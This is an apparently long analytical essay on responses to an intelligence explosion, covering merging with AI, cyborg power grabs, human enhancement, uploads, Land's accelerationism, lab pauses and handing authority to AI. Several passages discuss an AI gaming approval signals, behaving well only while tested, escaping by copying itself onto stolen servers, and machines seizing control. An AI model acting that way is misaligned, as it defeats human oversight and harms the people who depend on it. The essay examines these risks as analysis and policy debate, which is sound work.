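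The human brain is the best argument for merging as a route to alignment, because its older, less intelligent structures set goals that the cortex serves. But these parts evolved together over hundreds of millions of years, in animals that died if the two didn't work together. Nobody knows how to create the same relationship between a brain and a computer. Engineers might train the machine to do whatever makes the brain signal approval, but the machine could then learn to produce the signal directly. In 1954 the psychologists James Olds and Peter Milner found that rats would repeatedly press a lever to send a current into certain parts of their own brains. A machine that could write to the brain could stimulate its user in a similar way. Even the natural arrangement is imperfect, since people can satisfy a craving for sugar with a diet drink.

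If engineers knew how to make a machine care about what a person values, and not just about signals of approval, they could build that into a standalone machine, and merging would be unnecessary for alignment.

| Role of the merged AI | Who sets the goals | What has to be true of the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Weak tool | The person | It carries out commands reliably |
| Powerful tool | The person, in outline | It fills in the details as the person would wish |
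| Adviser | The person, relying on the AI for the facts | It is honest and does not steer by selection |
| Agent | The person and the AI | It wants what the person wants |

The weak tool is the only case that needs no alignment, but it would not let anyone keep pace with a superintelligence. In the other three cases, merging itself requires alignment, so it cannot replace it.

Merging could still make alignment somewhat easier. An implant might give the AI more information about what its user wants, and the user might notice and correct mistakes sooner. Merging could also spread power more widely if billions of people each had an AI that served only them. But most people would probably use models from a few companies, so one flaw or malicious update could affect hundreds of millions of people at once.

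### *Cyborg Takeover*

Even if engineers solved all this and a merged AI did exactly what its user wanted, only one person's aims would govern the result. In *Cyborg Takeover*, Soundar and alkjash (2026) argue that "cyborgs" (people and AI systems whose thinking is closely integrated, with or without an implant) will probably become dangerously capable before AI does alone. Earlier writers mostly hoped to use them for good, and Soundar and alkjash think the risk that such a team might seize power is neglected.

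Their argument builds on an earlier post, *Cyborg Periods*, which describes how the balance between people and machines can shift in a field. In a cyborg period, human–AI teams beat both people and AI working alone. In an AI period, machines have overtaken people, and the human contribution is "negligible to negative". Chess and go have had both. According to the post, some fields might never reach an AI period, and in others the cyborg period might be very short or never happen.

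Soundar and alkjash's main example is the generalized Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about the distribution of prime numbers. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, working with Anthropic's Claude, announced a solution. Soundar and alkjash had expected OpenAI to solve it first. OpenAI has a professional mathematics team, while Alpöge appears to have worked on the problem in his spare time. Mathematicians generally considered ChatGPT the stronger model for research, and by one tally it has produced about four times as many proofs as Claude.

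The example suggests that a gifted partner can make up for a weaker model, but it is only one case, and it doesn't show how far Claude would have got without Alpöge. In the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues reviewed, human–AI teams did worse on average than the better of the human or the AI working alone. But that average is not very reassuring, because a single exceptional team could do great harm.

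Soundar and alkjash also argue that safety measures designed for AI alone are not enough for cyborgs. A company can train its model to refuse to plan a coup and monitor what the model does, but a person could ask it for twenty harmless pieces of work and combine them privately. The AI would have done nothing wrong at any step, and a model perfectly loyal to its user would make the coup easier.

A pause in AI research might not remove the danger, since people could keep getting better at using existing models and engineers could keep improving the interfaces. This is a problem for anyone who wants to stop AI and enhance people instead. But a cyborg has weaknesses that an AI lacks, because its human half has to sleep, may have second thoughts, and can be found by the police. Soundar and alkjash label their post "paranoid speculation", and it is better evidence that the risk deserves study than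 that a takeover is likely.

### Whether more able people would stay trustworthy

People who enhanced themselves without an AI partner could also become dangerous. The bioethicist Nick Agar made this case in *Humanity's End* (2010), and *Agar Was Right, Just Not About Posthumans* (Hughes, 2026) summarises it. Agar thought that people's values depend on what kind of beings they are, so radically enhanced people would come to see their interests as separate from everyone else's. Even if the enhanced people meant well, ordinary people would live under a power they could not understand.

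James Hughes, one of the four transhumanists Agar set out to refute, still rejects the argument as a case against gradual, democratic human enhancement, but now thinks it is a strong case against creating alien machine minds. The distinction is reasonable, because a society that changes slowly can notice a problem and stop. But people who wanted to keep pace with an intelligence explosion would have to change as fast as the machines, so the kinds of enhancement Hughes defends are the least useful for keeping up.

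How likely someone's values are to change depends on the method. In *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* (2024), Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, a former alignment researcher who now works on human enhancement, says he thinks altered values are much more likely in uploads than in people with enhanced biological brains. The structures beneath the cortex strongly influence what people care about, and their cells are more varied than the cortex's, so they would take much more work to model. Engineers would fill in many details by trial and error until the upload worked. If the upload could still do mathematics but no longer loved its children, it might pass most of their tests.

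A fast upload would also have more time to change, and nobody knows what a human mind would be like after a thousand years of experience.

People whose values stayed the same might still misuse new powers. Much ordinary good behaviour depends on others being able to object, retaliate or vote someone out of office. Someone who has always been decent under those conditions has not shown how they would behave if nobody could stop them.

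These worries are greatest for the first upload, which might become superintelligent before anyone else could catch up. Feygin, Morris and Yampolskiy (2018), in *Uploading Brain into Computer*, assume that an upload would start with its donor's memories and values, and regard superintelligence as the inevitable next step. They compare choosing the donor to deciding what sort of god people want.

To design a selection process, they looked at how institutions had chosen judges, astronauts and the volunteers whose DNA scientists first sequenced. They want volunteers from all over the world, aged between 21 and 65, who care about other people's welfare and are not much interested in power. They would exclude people with a violent criminal record, serious brain injuries or certain psychiatric diagnoses, as well as the research team and their relatives. Applicants would take personality tests designed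 to be a little tedious, to put off anyone who was not serious. The remaining candidates would then live with one another and the researchers for as long as the project could afford.

The last stage would be much more informative than the tests, but the candidates would know the researchers were watching. The prize is a kind of immortality and perhaps unlimited power, so people who wanted power would have a strong reason to apply and to seem kind. Researchers have the same problem with an AI that might behave well only while they are testing it. Feygin and colleagues also give no evidence that the diagnoses on their list, which include bipolar disorder, make someone less trustworthy.

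One proposal is to upload several AI safety researchers at once, to reduce the danger from a single rogue. This would help only if the others could restrain one who went wrong. Suppose each upload independently has a 10 percent chance of turning out badly. With ten uploads, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65 percent, so a team is much more dangerous than an individual if one rogue is enough to cause a disaster. If a disaster takes at least six of the ten, the chance falls to about 1 in 7,000. But if the uploading process itself damaged people's values, the risks would not be independent, because the same fault might affect all ten.

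### Enhancement after a halt

Yudkowsky is among the best-known critics of the hope that people can keep pace with machines, but he wants people to become smarter. He and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, explain why in *Why would making humans smarter help?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They want governments to stop the development of superintelligence and then invest in several alternatives. They currently find modest human enhancement the most promising of these, because it would allow smarter researchers to work on alignment.

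Yudkowsky and Soares do not think alignment is impossible, but they think today's researchers are too poor at telling whether they have solved it. Alchemists sincerely believed they were close to turning lead into gold, and people survived to learn from that mistake, whereas a mistake about superintelligence might leave nobody alive to learn from it. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that Einstein worked out general relativity from very little evidence. They hope that people one or two steps beyond Einstein or the mathematician John von Neumann would notice when they were rationalising, and would expect an idea to work only when it would.

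Many AI researchers hope to hand the alignment problem to AI instead. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that an AI able to solve a problem the best human researchers cannot solve would already be smart enough to be dangerous, and that nobody could check whether its answer was safe. Humans, by contrast, are "pre-aligned". A modestly enhanced person would have the same kind of brain and emotions as everyone else, and would not have to stay sane while growing into a mind millions of times larger.

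As safeguards, Yudkowsky and Soares also propose that the people chosen for enhancement should be visibly altruistic from the start, that their intelligence should increase slowly, and that they should work in an institution that gives them good incentives. Both accept that it is still reasonable to worry about a power grab.

Yudkowsky and Soares insist that enhancement is "not a plan that can run alongside AI development", because even people well beyond Einstein's level probably could not solve alignment quickly in the middle of an arms race. Such people would need years or decades. A halt on all advanced AI would, while it lasted, answer Yudkowsky's 2008 objection that enhanced people might arrive too late. He and Soares are still very unsure that enhancement would work.

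Critics object that Yudkowsky and Soares should distrust enhanced people for the same reasons they distrust AI. Nobody can read values from a person's neurons or from an AI's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. If good behaviour is not enough evidence to trust an AI with great power, it should not be enough for a person with an unprecedented mind either. Anyone who thinks human kindness would survive a large increase in intelligence may also have reason to think an AI's would.

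Defenders reply that people already care about one another, and a small change to the brain would leave most of what makes them care intact. But companies train an AI to produce good answers, and very different inner goals could lead to the same answers. The AI might therefore never have cared about people, and making it smarter would not change that.

This reply is convincing for small enhancements, but good intentions don't guarantee good judgement. Von Neumann had ordinary human emotions and one of the best minds of his century, and around 1950 he favoured a preventive nuclear attack on the Soviet Union. Yudkowsky and Soares expect enhanced people to be less overconfident than he was, but nobody has shown that greater intelligence would reduce overconfidence.

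The reply is also weaker for large enhancements. Benson-Tilsen wants to create many people who are seven standard deviations above average, a level he expects about one person in a trillion to reach by chance. He stops at seven because he thinks going further would add unnecessary risk. But demographers estimate that roughly 117 billion people have ever been born, so probably nobody has reached even that level, and there are no examples of how such people behave.

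### How to make people smarter

Anyone proposing a way to make people smarter has to explain why it did not already evolve. If a simple change could do this without drawbacks, natural selection would probably have produced it. Benson-Tilsen's answer is that people now have resources that were not available during human evolution, such as reliable food, electricity and metal wires. They may also accept drawbacks that natural selection would have worked against, such as a brain that uses more energy.

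| Method | Expected gain | Main obstacles | Who could benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing or editing the genes of a future child | About 50 IQ points | Getting the chemical marks on the DNA right for healthy development | Only people not yet born |
| Editing genes in an adult brain | At most 30 to 45 IQ points | Reaching enough cells; damage to DNA; many of the genes matter only in childhood | Adults |
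| Drugs that return brain areas to a more childlike state of learning | Unknown | Unknown side effects; some childhood abilities may be gone for good | Adults |
| Electronic links within one brain or between two | Unknown | Perhaps a million connections needed, against fewer than 10,000 in 2024; electrodes kill neurons | Adults |
| Transplanting 100 million or more neurons | Unknown | Growing good neurons and getting them to connect usefully | Adults |
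| Uploading | No fixed limit | Poor understanding of slow processes in neurons; altered values | Anyone who could be scanned |

These are Benson-Tilsen's estimates, and he is confident only about changing the genes of future children. He also thinks ordinary brain–computer interfaces would not help much with hard problems, because nobody knows how to write software that would improve a brain's thinking. A link between two brains avoids this problem because neurons can already work with other neurons.

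He calculates the gain from genetic selection by multiplying two numbers. One measures how far above average a child's genetic score for intelligence would be. The other measures how well the score predicts intelligence:

gain = score above average × √(share of variation explained).

Existing scores explain about 12 percent of the variation in IQ. The square root of 0.12 is about 0.35, which he rounds down to a third, so a genome whose score was 10 standard deviations above average would add about 3.3 standard deviations of intelligence, or 50 IQ points. The child of average parents would then have an IQ of about 150, which is unusual but far short of Benson-Tilsen's target of seven standard deviations above average, or an IQ of 205. Reaching that target with the same genome would require a score that explained about half of the variation.

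The formula assumes that the effects of genes keep adding up far beyond anything researchers have observed. The scores also partly reflect family background, since parents who pass on these genes often provide more education. The real gain could therefore be much smaller than 50 points.

Even if the method worked tomorrow, the children would have to grow up. A commenter on Benson-Tilsen's overview, who had researched enhancement for several years before moving to AI alignment, thought genetic methods could achieve a great deal over several generations but that there was not time for even one. Benson-Tilsen disagreed in a later exchange, saying there was quite a substantial chance of having enough time and that implants or drugs could in theory arrive much sooner. But adult methods are faster only if they work, and the table has a number for just one of them.

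The children would also be free to do something else with their lives. The people raising them to solve alignment would have to persuade them to work on it, and forcing them would give them good reason to distrust those in charge.

### Whether smarter people would make AI safer

Benson-Tilsen has published arguments on both sides of this question. In *HIA and X-risk part 1* (2025), he argues that human intelligence amplification (HIA) would reduce the risk of extinction from AI. One of his arguments is the reversal test, which Bostrom and the philosopher Toby Ord proposed in 2006. Few people think that making everyone less intelligent would reduce the risk. It would be a strange coincidence if the present level of intelligence were exactly the best one, so an increase would probably help.

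He argues more specifically that good outcomes need more ideas than bad ones. Anyone with a knife can cut a patient, but cutting in a way that helps takes a great deal of knowledge. Developers can fail repeatedly on the way to a dangerous AI, while a safe superintelligence may have to work the first time, so building one requires more understanding in advance. He also expects smarter AI researchers to recognise the danger sooner. And if millions of geniuses were already curing diseases, people would have less reason to take risks with AI.

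*HIA and X-risk part 2* (2026) lists reasons why enhancement might increase the risk, although Benson-Tilsen does not accept all of them. Speculative AI research lacks new ideas more than anything else, and very intelligent people often enjoy that kind of work. Governments would have trouble detecting it because it needs no giant data centres. Regulation is slower because it depends on explanation and negotiation, much of which would fall to people who had not been enhanced, so smarter researchers might escape it.

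A simple calculation shows what enhancement would have to achieve if AI development continued. Suppose that at today's pace alignment will take *A* years and superintelligence *C* years. After *t* years, enhanced people arrive and make alignment research *a* times faster and other AI research *c* times faster. If *t* is less than *C*, and *C* is less than *A*, alignment comes first only if

*a*/*c* > (*A* − *t*)/(*C* − *t*).

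If *A* is 60 and *C* is 30, enhancement today would have to speed up alignment more than twice as much as it sped up the rest of AI research. After 20 years the ratio would have to be more than four, and after 25 years more than seven. The later enhancement arrives, the more it has to favor alignment. Yudkowsky and Soares want a halt first because it would keep *C* from running down.

The calculation also weakens the reversal test. If everyone were less intelligent and all research took twice as long, superintelligence would still come before alignment, but governments would have twice as many years to agree on a halt. A less intelligent population would therefore not obviously face a greater risk from AI. Benson-Tilsen's argument that good outcomes need more ideas is stronger, but it supports enhancement mainly in a world where something, such as a halt, already prevents the bad outcomes.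 Even then, the halt would have to restrain people much smarter than those who designed it.

He assumes that enhancement would be open to everyone. He considers restricting it to people of good character largely unworkable and ethically very troubling. Wide access would also let the majority keep any dangerous minority in check. But Yudkowsky and Soares would choose enhanced researchers for their altruism, and people who wanted to build superintelligence could also use a method that was available to everyone.

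### Pearce's biological explosion

The British philosopher David Pearce, who founded the World Transhumanist Association with Bostrom in 1998, expects an intelligence explosion among enhanced people instead of machines. In a 2012 essay, he calls this the "biointelligence explosion". People would rewrite their own genes with the help of specialised AI, first a few and eventually hundreds. Each generation would be better than the last at improving the next, as Good imagined machines would be. Pearce also wants to use these methods to end ageing and suffering.

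He thinks humanity's successors will be its biological descendants because he doubts that digital computers can ever be conscious. A mind that felt nothing might solve difficult equations, but it would not know what pain was, so in his view it would lack an essential part of intelligence. He expects "full-spectrum" superintelligence to include an intimate understanding of what others feel, and to be kind as a result. If he is right, the problem of goals largely disappears, because beings who became much more intelligent would also become more compassionate.

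Ordinary experience only partly supports this. Understanding how others feel often makes people kinder, but it also helps con artists deceive their victims. Pearce could answer that a con artist merely knows about the victim's pain, whereas a superintelligence would feel it. He would still have to show that genetic engineers would choose to create that capacity, and parents who wanted their children to succeed might prefer them to be clever instead.

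Pearce's doubts about machine consciousness would not protect people even if they were correct. A machine could take control of factories and weapons without feeling anything, and it would not have to wait 20 years or more for each generation to grow up. Pearce's explosion of human intelligence would therefore need something to stop the machine explosion first. It would also need AI good enough to redesign a human genome, and someone would have to make sure that AI never redesigned itself.

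## What each view leaves for humans to decide

Pearce's biological explosion and Yudkowsky and Soares's plan for smarter researchers would work only if somebody stopped the machines first. The main views of the intelligence explosion disagree about whether anybody could stop them.

| View | Who acts | When | What they can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advocates of merging | Each person | Before, during and after the explosion | Their own body and mind |
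| Activist critics | AI developers and governments | Before the explosion | How the first superintelligent machine works, or whether anyone builds it |
| Fatalist critics | Nobody | Never | Nothing that affects the outcome |

### Changing oneself

Max More set out the ethic behind merging in the *Extropian Principles*, which he revised several times in the 1990s. "Extropy" was his movement's word for growth in intelligence, order and vitality, the opposite of entropy. The 1998 version has seven principles, including self-transformation, self-direction and open society. Self-transformation means continually improving one's mind, body and character through reason and experiment. Self-direction means thinking for oneself and taking responsibility for the results. Open society means opposing authoritarian control and spreading power widely.

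On this view, people can still make choices during an intelligence explosion. A person could get a memory implant in one decade and upload in the next, judging each step by how the last one turned out. Max More disliked the idea of a single event that would settle everything. In a 2002 exchange with Kurzweil, he worried that some people would treat the Singularity like the Rapture and simply wait for it.

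His worry was reasonable, but self-transformation gives people control only over themselves. Someone who doubles their intelligence still has no say in what a laboratory builds. Experiments also take time. If judging an implant takes a year, a person can judge ten in a decade but only one in an explosion that lasts 18 months. More's ethic therefore works much better in a soft takeoff than in a hard one.

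Musk still backs technology to amplify the brain, but he has repeated his view that superintelligence will leave people "like pet Labradors", according to Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*. The comparison suggests that people could be healthy and capable and still have no say in major decisions about their lives.

### Choosing the first machine

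Activists think human choices matter mainly before the explosion. They argue that once a machine can improve itself and resist correction, people will get what they want only if the machine's goals already include it. Its designers would be choosing goals that nobody could change later.

Under More's principles, every adult has something to decide, whereas the activist view leaves the most important decision to the few thousand people who design the most advanced AI and the governments that regulate them. Everyone else can influence it only by voting or campaigning. Activists disagree about how many people need to be involved. One company might be able to build the first machine well, but a halt would need many governments to agree.

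All this assumes that there will be a "first machine". If thousands of AI systems improve gradually and trade with one another, as Hanson expects, no one design will determine the future. People would then have more chances to correct mistakes, but no single choice would ensure a good outcome.

### Land's circuit

Nick Land taught philosophy at the University of Warwick in the 1990s and helped found the Cybernetic Culture Research Unit, a group that mixed philosophy with science fiction and the occult. He later moved to Shanghai and became a leading writer of the anti-democratic "neoreactionary" right. People usually call him an accelerationist, not a singularitarian, but like singularitarians, he expects runaway machine intelligence to decide the future.

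Land explains his position in *A Quick-and-Dirty Introduction to Accelerationism* by contrasting two kinds of feedback. Negative feedback keeps a system steady, as when a thermostat turns off the heating in a warm room. Positive feedback amplifies a change, as when a microphone picks up its own loudspeaker and the sound builds to a howl.

Land thinks modern capitalism is a positive feedback circuit. Trade pays for industry, and industry produces more to trade. Sales of computer chips, for example, pay for better chips, which help engineers design the next ones. As the feedback strengthens, the circuit depends less on anything outside itself, including human decisions. It has no purpose except to grow, and mankind is "its temporary host, not its master".

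Land argues that people are running out of time to use laws and moral rules as the thermostat. In his view, the time available for each decision keeps shrinking, though people assume that if there was ever time to think, there still is. He suspects that any public debate about acceleration begins "just in time to be too late". For example, if a legislature takes two years to pass a law and a new generation of AI arrives every three months, the law will be eight generations out of date when it takes effect.

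He also thinks that people's tools have gradually become their goals, which he calls a "means-ends reversal" in a blog essay quoted in Palladium's *Make Yourself Human Again*. People invented money to get things they wanted, but a company that began by making shoes may end up making whatever earns the most money. Palladium summarizes Land as saying that capitalism is already an artificial intelligence, which for now runs partly on human brains. People still have roles in it as workers, owners and customers, but only until something cheaper can fill them.

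This reasoning is behind Land's best-known sentence, from his mid-1990s essay "Meltdown": "nothing human makes it out of the near future". In his view, people could drop out of a process that no longer depended on them, even if machines never rose up and killed everyone.

In Land's view, merging would not save humans either. In *Spirit in the Crypt* (2019), the philosopher Vincent Lê quotes another early essay by Land, in which Land expects thought to advance "through a becoming inhuman of cognition", as thinking moves out of human heads and into a planetary network of machines. Land sees this move as one of the ways in which the human part disappears, though a transhumanist might call it an escape.

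Lê argues in *The no-human future* (2026) that Land has always wanted to undermine the human habit of treating the universe as if it revolved around us. Around 1988 he hoped a revolution against capitalism would do this, but by 1993 he had decided that capitalism's own technology would do it better. This aim separates him from Silicon Valley's "effective accelerationists", who also want faster AI. One of them, the investor Marc Andreessen, wrote that "the techno-capital machine works for us", whereas Land thinks people work for the machine.

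### Intelligence and goals

Many AI safety researchers accept Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. For example, a superintelligent machine's only goal might be to make paper clips. Activists rely on this idea when they say that the first machine's goals matter so much.

Land rejects the thesis, partly because of his view of where goals come from. The AI researcher Steve Omohundro argued that an advanced machine would have reason to protect itself, gather resources and improve its own abilities, whatever its other goals. Most researchers regard these aims as means to other ends. Land thinks they are the only real ends, because every goal in nature began as an aid to survival and then grew beyond its original use. He also argues that a mind that uses its intelligence to become more intelligent will beat any mind that pursues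 something else.

The argument from origins rests on a confusion between a goal's history and its content. Parental love evolved because it helped people pass on their genes, but adoptive parents love children who don't carry theirs. The argument from competition is better, but it doesn't contradict the orthogonality thesis, which is only that a machine devoted to making paper clips could exist, not that it would defeat its rivals.

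Land adapted a thought experiment about Gandhi to argue that nobody can consistently put any value above intelligence. In the original, Gandhi refuses a pill that would make him want to kill people, because he does not now want anyone to die. Land's pill would make Gandhi far more intelligent, but might also change his values in ways he could not predict. Land thinks refusing it would be self-defeating, because Gandhi would be using his weaker judgement to turn down better judgement.

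However, Gandhi could also wait for a safer pill or try a small dose. He could reasonably refuse it too, because it might improve his reasoning but remove his concern for other people. A patient would not want a surgeon to take such a pill for the same reason.

### Whether goals or growth would win

Land's argument from competition assumes that the competition never ends, but a machine with a lasting goal might be able to end it. If the strategy-stealing assumption holds, such a machine could grow as fast as one that valued growth for its own sake, then pursue its goal once it had no rivals left. If no machine ever won outright, the machine with the lasting goal might have to put it off forever, and Carlsmith's "locusts" would make the contest even harder.

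In a hard takeoff, where intelligence explodes suddenly in one laboratory, the first machine would be more likely to win outright because it could get far ahead before anyone else caught up. If it won, its goals would last, and the activists would be right to worry about them. Land's prediction is more plausible in a slower takeoff with many competitors. Earlier choices about the first machine would therefore matter most in a hard takeoff, even though people would have the least control once it began.

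In principle, people could also end the competition by forming a singleton like the one Bostrom proposed, but only while they were still more powerful than the machines.

The Iranian philosopher Reza Negarestani was once strongly influenced by Land but now disagrees with him. In *Intelligence and Spirit* (2018), he argues that reasoning beings can criticise and replace the rules they live by. He concludes that capitalism is not the end of history, since people can agree on new rules for how society should work. Lê finds ten objections to Land in the book and thinks Land can answer all of them.

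Lê draws Land's answers from Land's work on bitcoin, a digital currency whose software establishes which payments are genuine, so no judge or committee has to decide. For Land, this shows that a machine can separate truth from appearance without a community discussing it.

The history of bitcoin gives some support to Negarestani. In August 2010, somebody exploited a bug to create about 184 billion bitcoins, when there were supposed to be at most 21 million. Within a day, developers had fixed the software and enough users had adopted the fix to erase the false coins. The software can settle ordinary payments automatically, but people still decided which version to run.

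### Choices and trends

Part of Land's position is true by definition. He says that anything able to keep acceleration going is "by essence" capital, so if a communist state built superintelligence by central planning, that state would count as capital too. No example could show that something other than capital drives acceleration. But we can't infer from this definition whether governments or voters could slow acceleration down.

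*Is Anyone in Control of AI?* (Rhodes, 2026) describes how responsibility for AI goes round in a circle. AI companies say only the government can slow them down, while the government says the market will set the pace. Both say they can't stop because they are in a race with China. Each may be right that it can do little alone, but their choices make up the trend, so they could change it if they can act together.

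People have reversed such trends before. Manufacturers increased their output of ozone-destroying chemicals for decades because the chemicals were useful and profitable. After governments signed the Montreal Protocol in 1987, countries phased out almost all of these chemicals. Slowing AI would be harder because nobody has a harmless substitute for superintelligence, whereas chemists found substitutes that did the same job as the ozone-destroying chemicals.

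The belief that nobody can stop AI may help to make itself true, because people who are sure that resistance will fail have little reason to resist. The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026) reports a lecture by Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures. Ball said that the AI industry has largely accepted that machines will replace people as the driving force in society. He said this view is accepted "because people share the intuition that it is inevitable", not because they think it is good.

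Palladium accepts that Land may be right about the outcome, but objects that claims of inevitability demoralise opponents and make it seem that they can only join in. Even if AI will certainly replace humanity, nobody has to help it. Palladium advises people to pursue their ambitions and try to live well instead of giving up their lives to AI or to the fear of it. This is good advice for keeping a sense of purpose, but it would do nothing to slow the process, even if everyone followed it.

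### Roden's disconnection

The British philosopher David Roden also thinks technology escapes people's purposes, but he makes weaker claims than Land about where it is going. In *Posthuman Life* (2015), he defines posthumans by their independence, not by their bodies or their intelligence. He starts from "wide humanity", which includes people and everything that depends on its role in human life, such as cities, crops and laptops. A being becomes posthuman through "disconnection", when technical changes allow it to leave that system and act for its own purposes. Its descendants outside the system are posthuman too.

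By this definition, a superintelligent program that only served a bank's customers would still be part of wide humanity. A much less intelligent program would no longer be part of it if the program copied itself onto stolen servers, earned its own money and served nobody. A person whose implant needed regular updates from a company would still be included, but an upload that owned its own chips and power station might not be.

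People who merge with machines could go on living in human society, or they could become so independent that they no longer belong to it.

Roden argues that technology is hard to control because techniques can move from one use to another. Engineers developed graphics chips for video games, and researchers later used them to train AI. Each new use also changes what other inventions can do, so nobody can foresee where the system is heading. Unlike Land, Roden doesn't conclude that the system has a purpose of its own; he thinks it is out of control because nothing controls it. If he is right, something human may survive, but this isn't guaranteed.

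He also thinks that people can't know what posthumans would be like before any exist. To judge whether disconnection was good or bad, people would have to create posthumans or become posthuman themselves. That would be dangerous, because they might not be able to reverse it if it went badly.

Negarestani denies that such minds could be completely alien, because he thinks any general intelligence needs a shared language and a community in which to give and ask for reasons. But machines might meet that requirement by talking to one another.

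Roden's definition suggests that people can still decide how much machines depend on them. Governments could forbid AI systems to own property, run their own data centres or hire people without a responsible human owner. Such rules would make disconnection harder, though they would not make the machines care about people.

### An implant that every rival has

Suppose a lawyer's rivals all have implants that let them work faster. More's principle of self-direction implies that she should decide for herself whether to get one, but her rivals' choices have changed her options.

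Suppose an implant costs each lawyer $20,000 a year in fees, risk and discomfort, while going without one costs $50,000 a year multiplied by the share of rivals who have one. A lawyer who cares only about money should refuse the implant if fewer than 40 percent of her rivals have one and accept it if more do. The first 40 percent would need another reason, such as an injury, curiosity or an employer who paid. After that, the rest would follow even if they all wished nobody had started. Each would bear a cost of $20,000 a year and gain no advantage over the others, although their clients might benefit from quicker work.

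The lawyers' professional body could ban implants, most easily while few members had them. Sports federations can ban drugs in a similar way because they control who may compete and can test athletes. But an implant ban would not bind lawyers in other countries, or an AI that did legal work without a lawyer.

Land would say that competition will replace the lawyer if she refuses. But people who reject a technology can fall behind without disappearing. Amish congregations in North America decide together which technologies to accept, and their population has grown to more than 400,000, doubling about every 20 years. They can live this way because they trade with their neighbours and American law protects them. In a world run by superintelligent machines, the lawyer could live as the Amish do only if the machines protected her.

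The lawyer's choice barely affects whether anyone builds a dangerous machine, as an activist would point out, but that doesn't help her decide. She could still insist on an implant that surgeons can remove and that nobody can update without her consent. She would have more power to demand these terms if she and other lawyers negotiated before most of them had bought implants.

### A laboratory that would stop if others did

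A laboratory that fears superintelligence faces a similar choice with much higher stakes, and in late 2026 people who shared that fear disagreed about what it should do. The writer Scott Alexander criticised a strategy he called SURA, for "Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness", in which people quit their company and warn the public if they think it is building something that could end the world. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, disagrees with Alexander but notes that he still supports a global pause.

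Alexander also wants to keep a fallback available. The more careful companies would race ahead, use their lead to make their AI safer, and release it only when less careful rivals were about to catch up. Vitalik Buterin (2026), in *Contra Scott on SURA*, replies that in practice this is the same plan held by people who openly want their own side to dominate. Both groups start from the belief that "we are the good guys" and conclude that the good guys should go faster.

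Buterin's comparison does not prove the fallback wrong, because one company might really be more careful than the rest. But every company that trusts itself can reason the same way. If they all speed up to get a lead, they may all have little time left for safety.

Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, proposes a conditional pause in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (2026). A leading company would publicly stop its most advanced training and move the staff to safety research and products. If no other company followed, it would resume training. This avoids a deadlock in which two companies each promise to stop once the other does, so neither stops.

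A trial pause can be worthwhile even if it will probably fail. Suppose that a company loses two months of its lead if nobody follows, and that everybody gains 24 months to work on safety if the others do. Let *p* be the chance that they follow. If the company values each month equally, it should try the pause when

24*p* > 2(1 − *p*),

which means when *p* is above about 8 percent. If it valued a month of lead five times as much as a month of shared delay, *p* would have to be above about 29 percent.

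Irving admits that a conditional promise is in one way harder to keep than a simple one, because the company would have to decide whether its rivals had really stopped, and the evidence might be ambiguous. Outside evaluators could help. According to *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (Huamani, 2026), Anthropic and OpenAI have both committed to giving independent evaluators the same kind of access as employees. Amodei proposes giving them offices, badges and company laptops. If they were also allowed to tell each company whether the other had stopped, neither would have to guess. But they could not report on companies in China that had not let them in.

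Land would expect money and talented staff to move to whichever companies kept going. In a post quoted in *Being Against Handoverism* (Mowshowitz, 2026), an OpenAI employee who writes as "roon" similarly said that whatever goal organisations start with, they "converge to bringing it about faster", where "it" is a future run by machines. Anthropic's history fits this pattern. Its founders left OpenAI to start a company that presents itself as more responsible, and it became one of the leaders in the race. But both companies have also paused or delayed training in 2026, so they can still resist the strong pressure of competition.

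Advocates of merging can offer a laboratory little help in deciding whether to train a dangerous model, because their advice is about improving oneself. More's preference for open experiment even counts against a compulsory halt, although a halt might be the only way to give people enough time to transform themselves.

### A state that can take its decisions back

Governments already delegate some decisions but keep the right to take them back. In 1997 the British government let the Bank of England set interest rates. The government still chooses the inflation target, and the Treasury can overrule the bank in an extreme economic emergency. The arrangement works partly because politicians can see whether prices are rising. A state could delegate in a similar way to a machine that made better decisions than its ministers, but it might be much harder to judge the results or take back control.

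In November 2026, AI leaders argued in public about whether people should ever hand over power in this way. Mills reported on November 25 that some Anthropic employees had come to agree that humanity will, and in many cases should, safely give authority to superintelligent systems. According to Mills, they reason that once AI can prevent disasters better than anyone else, refusing to hand over authority becomes irrational or even unethical. They compare this to letting self-driving cars take over once the cars are safer than human drivers.

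Mills also cited past remarks by Amodei, who had said in February that people would really want to turn decisions over to AI in "life-critical, safety-critical cases". But Amodei had also said that in many cases people would want to stay in charge even if they made worse decisions. Lawyers in a court case had revealed an old company slide that described a "utopia ruled by god in a box". An Anthropic spokesperson replied that Amodei has often argued for human control and that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

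Other leaders had already spoken up for human control without naming Anthropic. Alexandr Wang, Meta's head of AI, said people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI. Altman called a gradual handover a "terrible idea", according to Castro (2026) in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*.

Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. He opposes letting AI govern society, but he thinks letting it complete a task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug, is often desirable and could save many lives. In *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026), he also accuses rivals of repeating slogans about human control "without actually doing anything different in their products". Axios stood by its report.

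Mowshowitz finds that Amodei's denial matches his other public statements, and doubts that the company ever fully approved the slide. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, argues that one can reasonably infer support for a handover from Amodei's writing and from more explicit statements by other Anthropic leaders. Amodei and Altman now say much the same thing on the narrow question of whether machines should govern.

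Amodei's distinction is useful, but a state could cross the line it draws without noticing. Suppose a state lets an AI decide ten million benefit claims a year. Each decision is a task, but together they determine who gets help, which is a large part of welfare policy. "Gradual Disempowerment", by Kulveit and colleagues, describes how people might lose power through many such steps.

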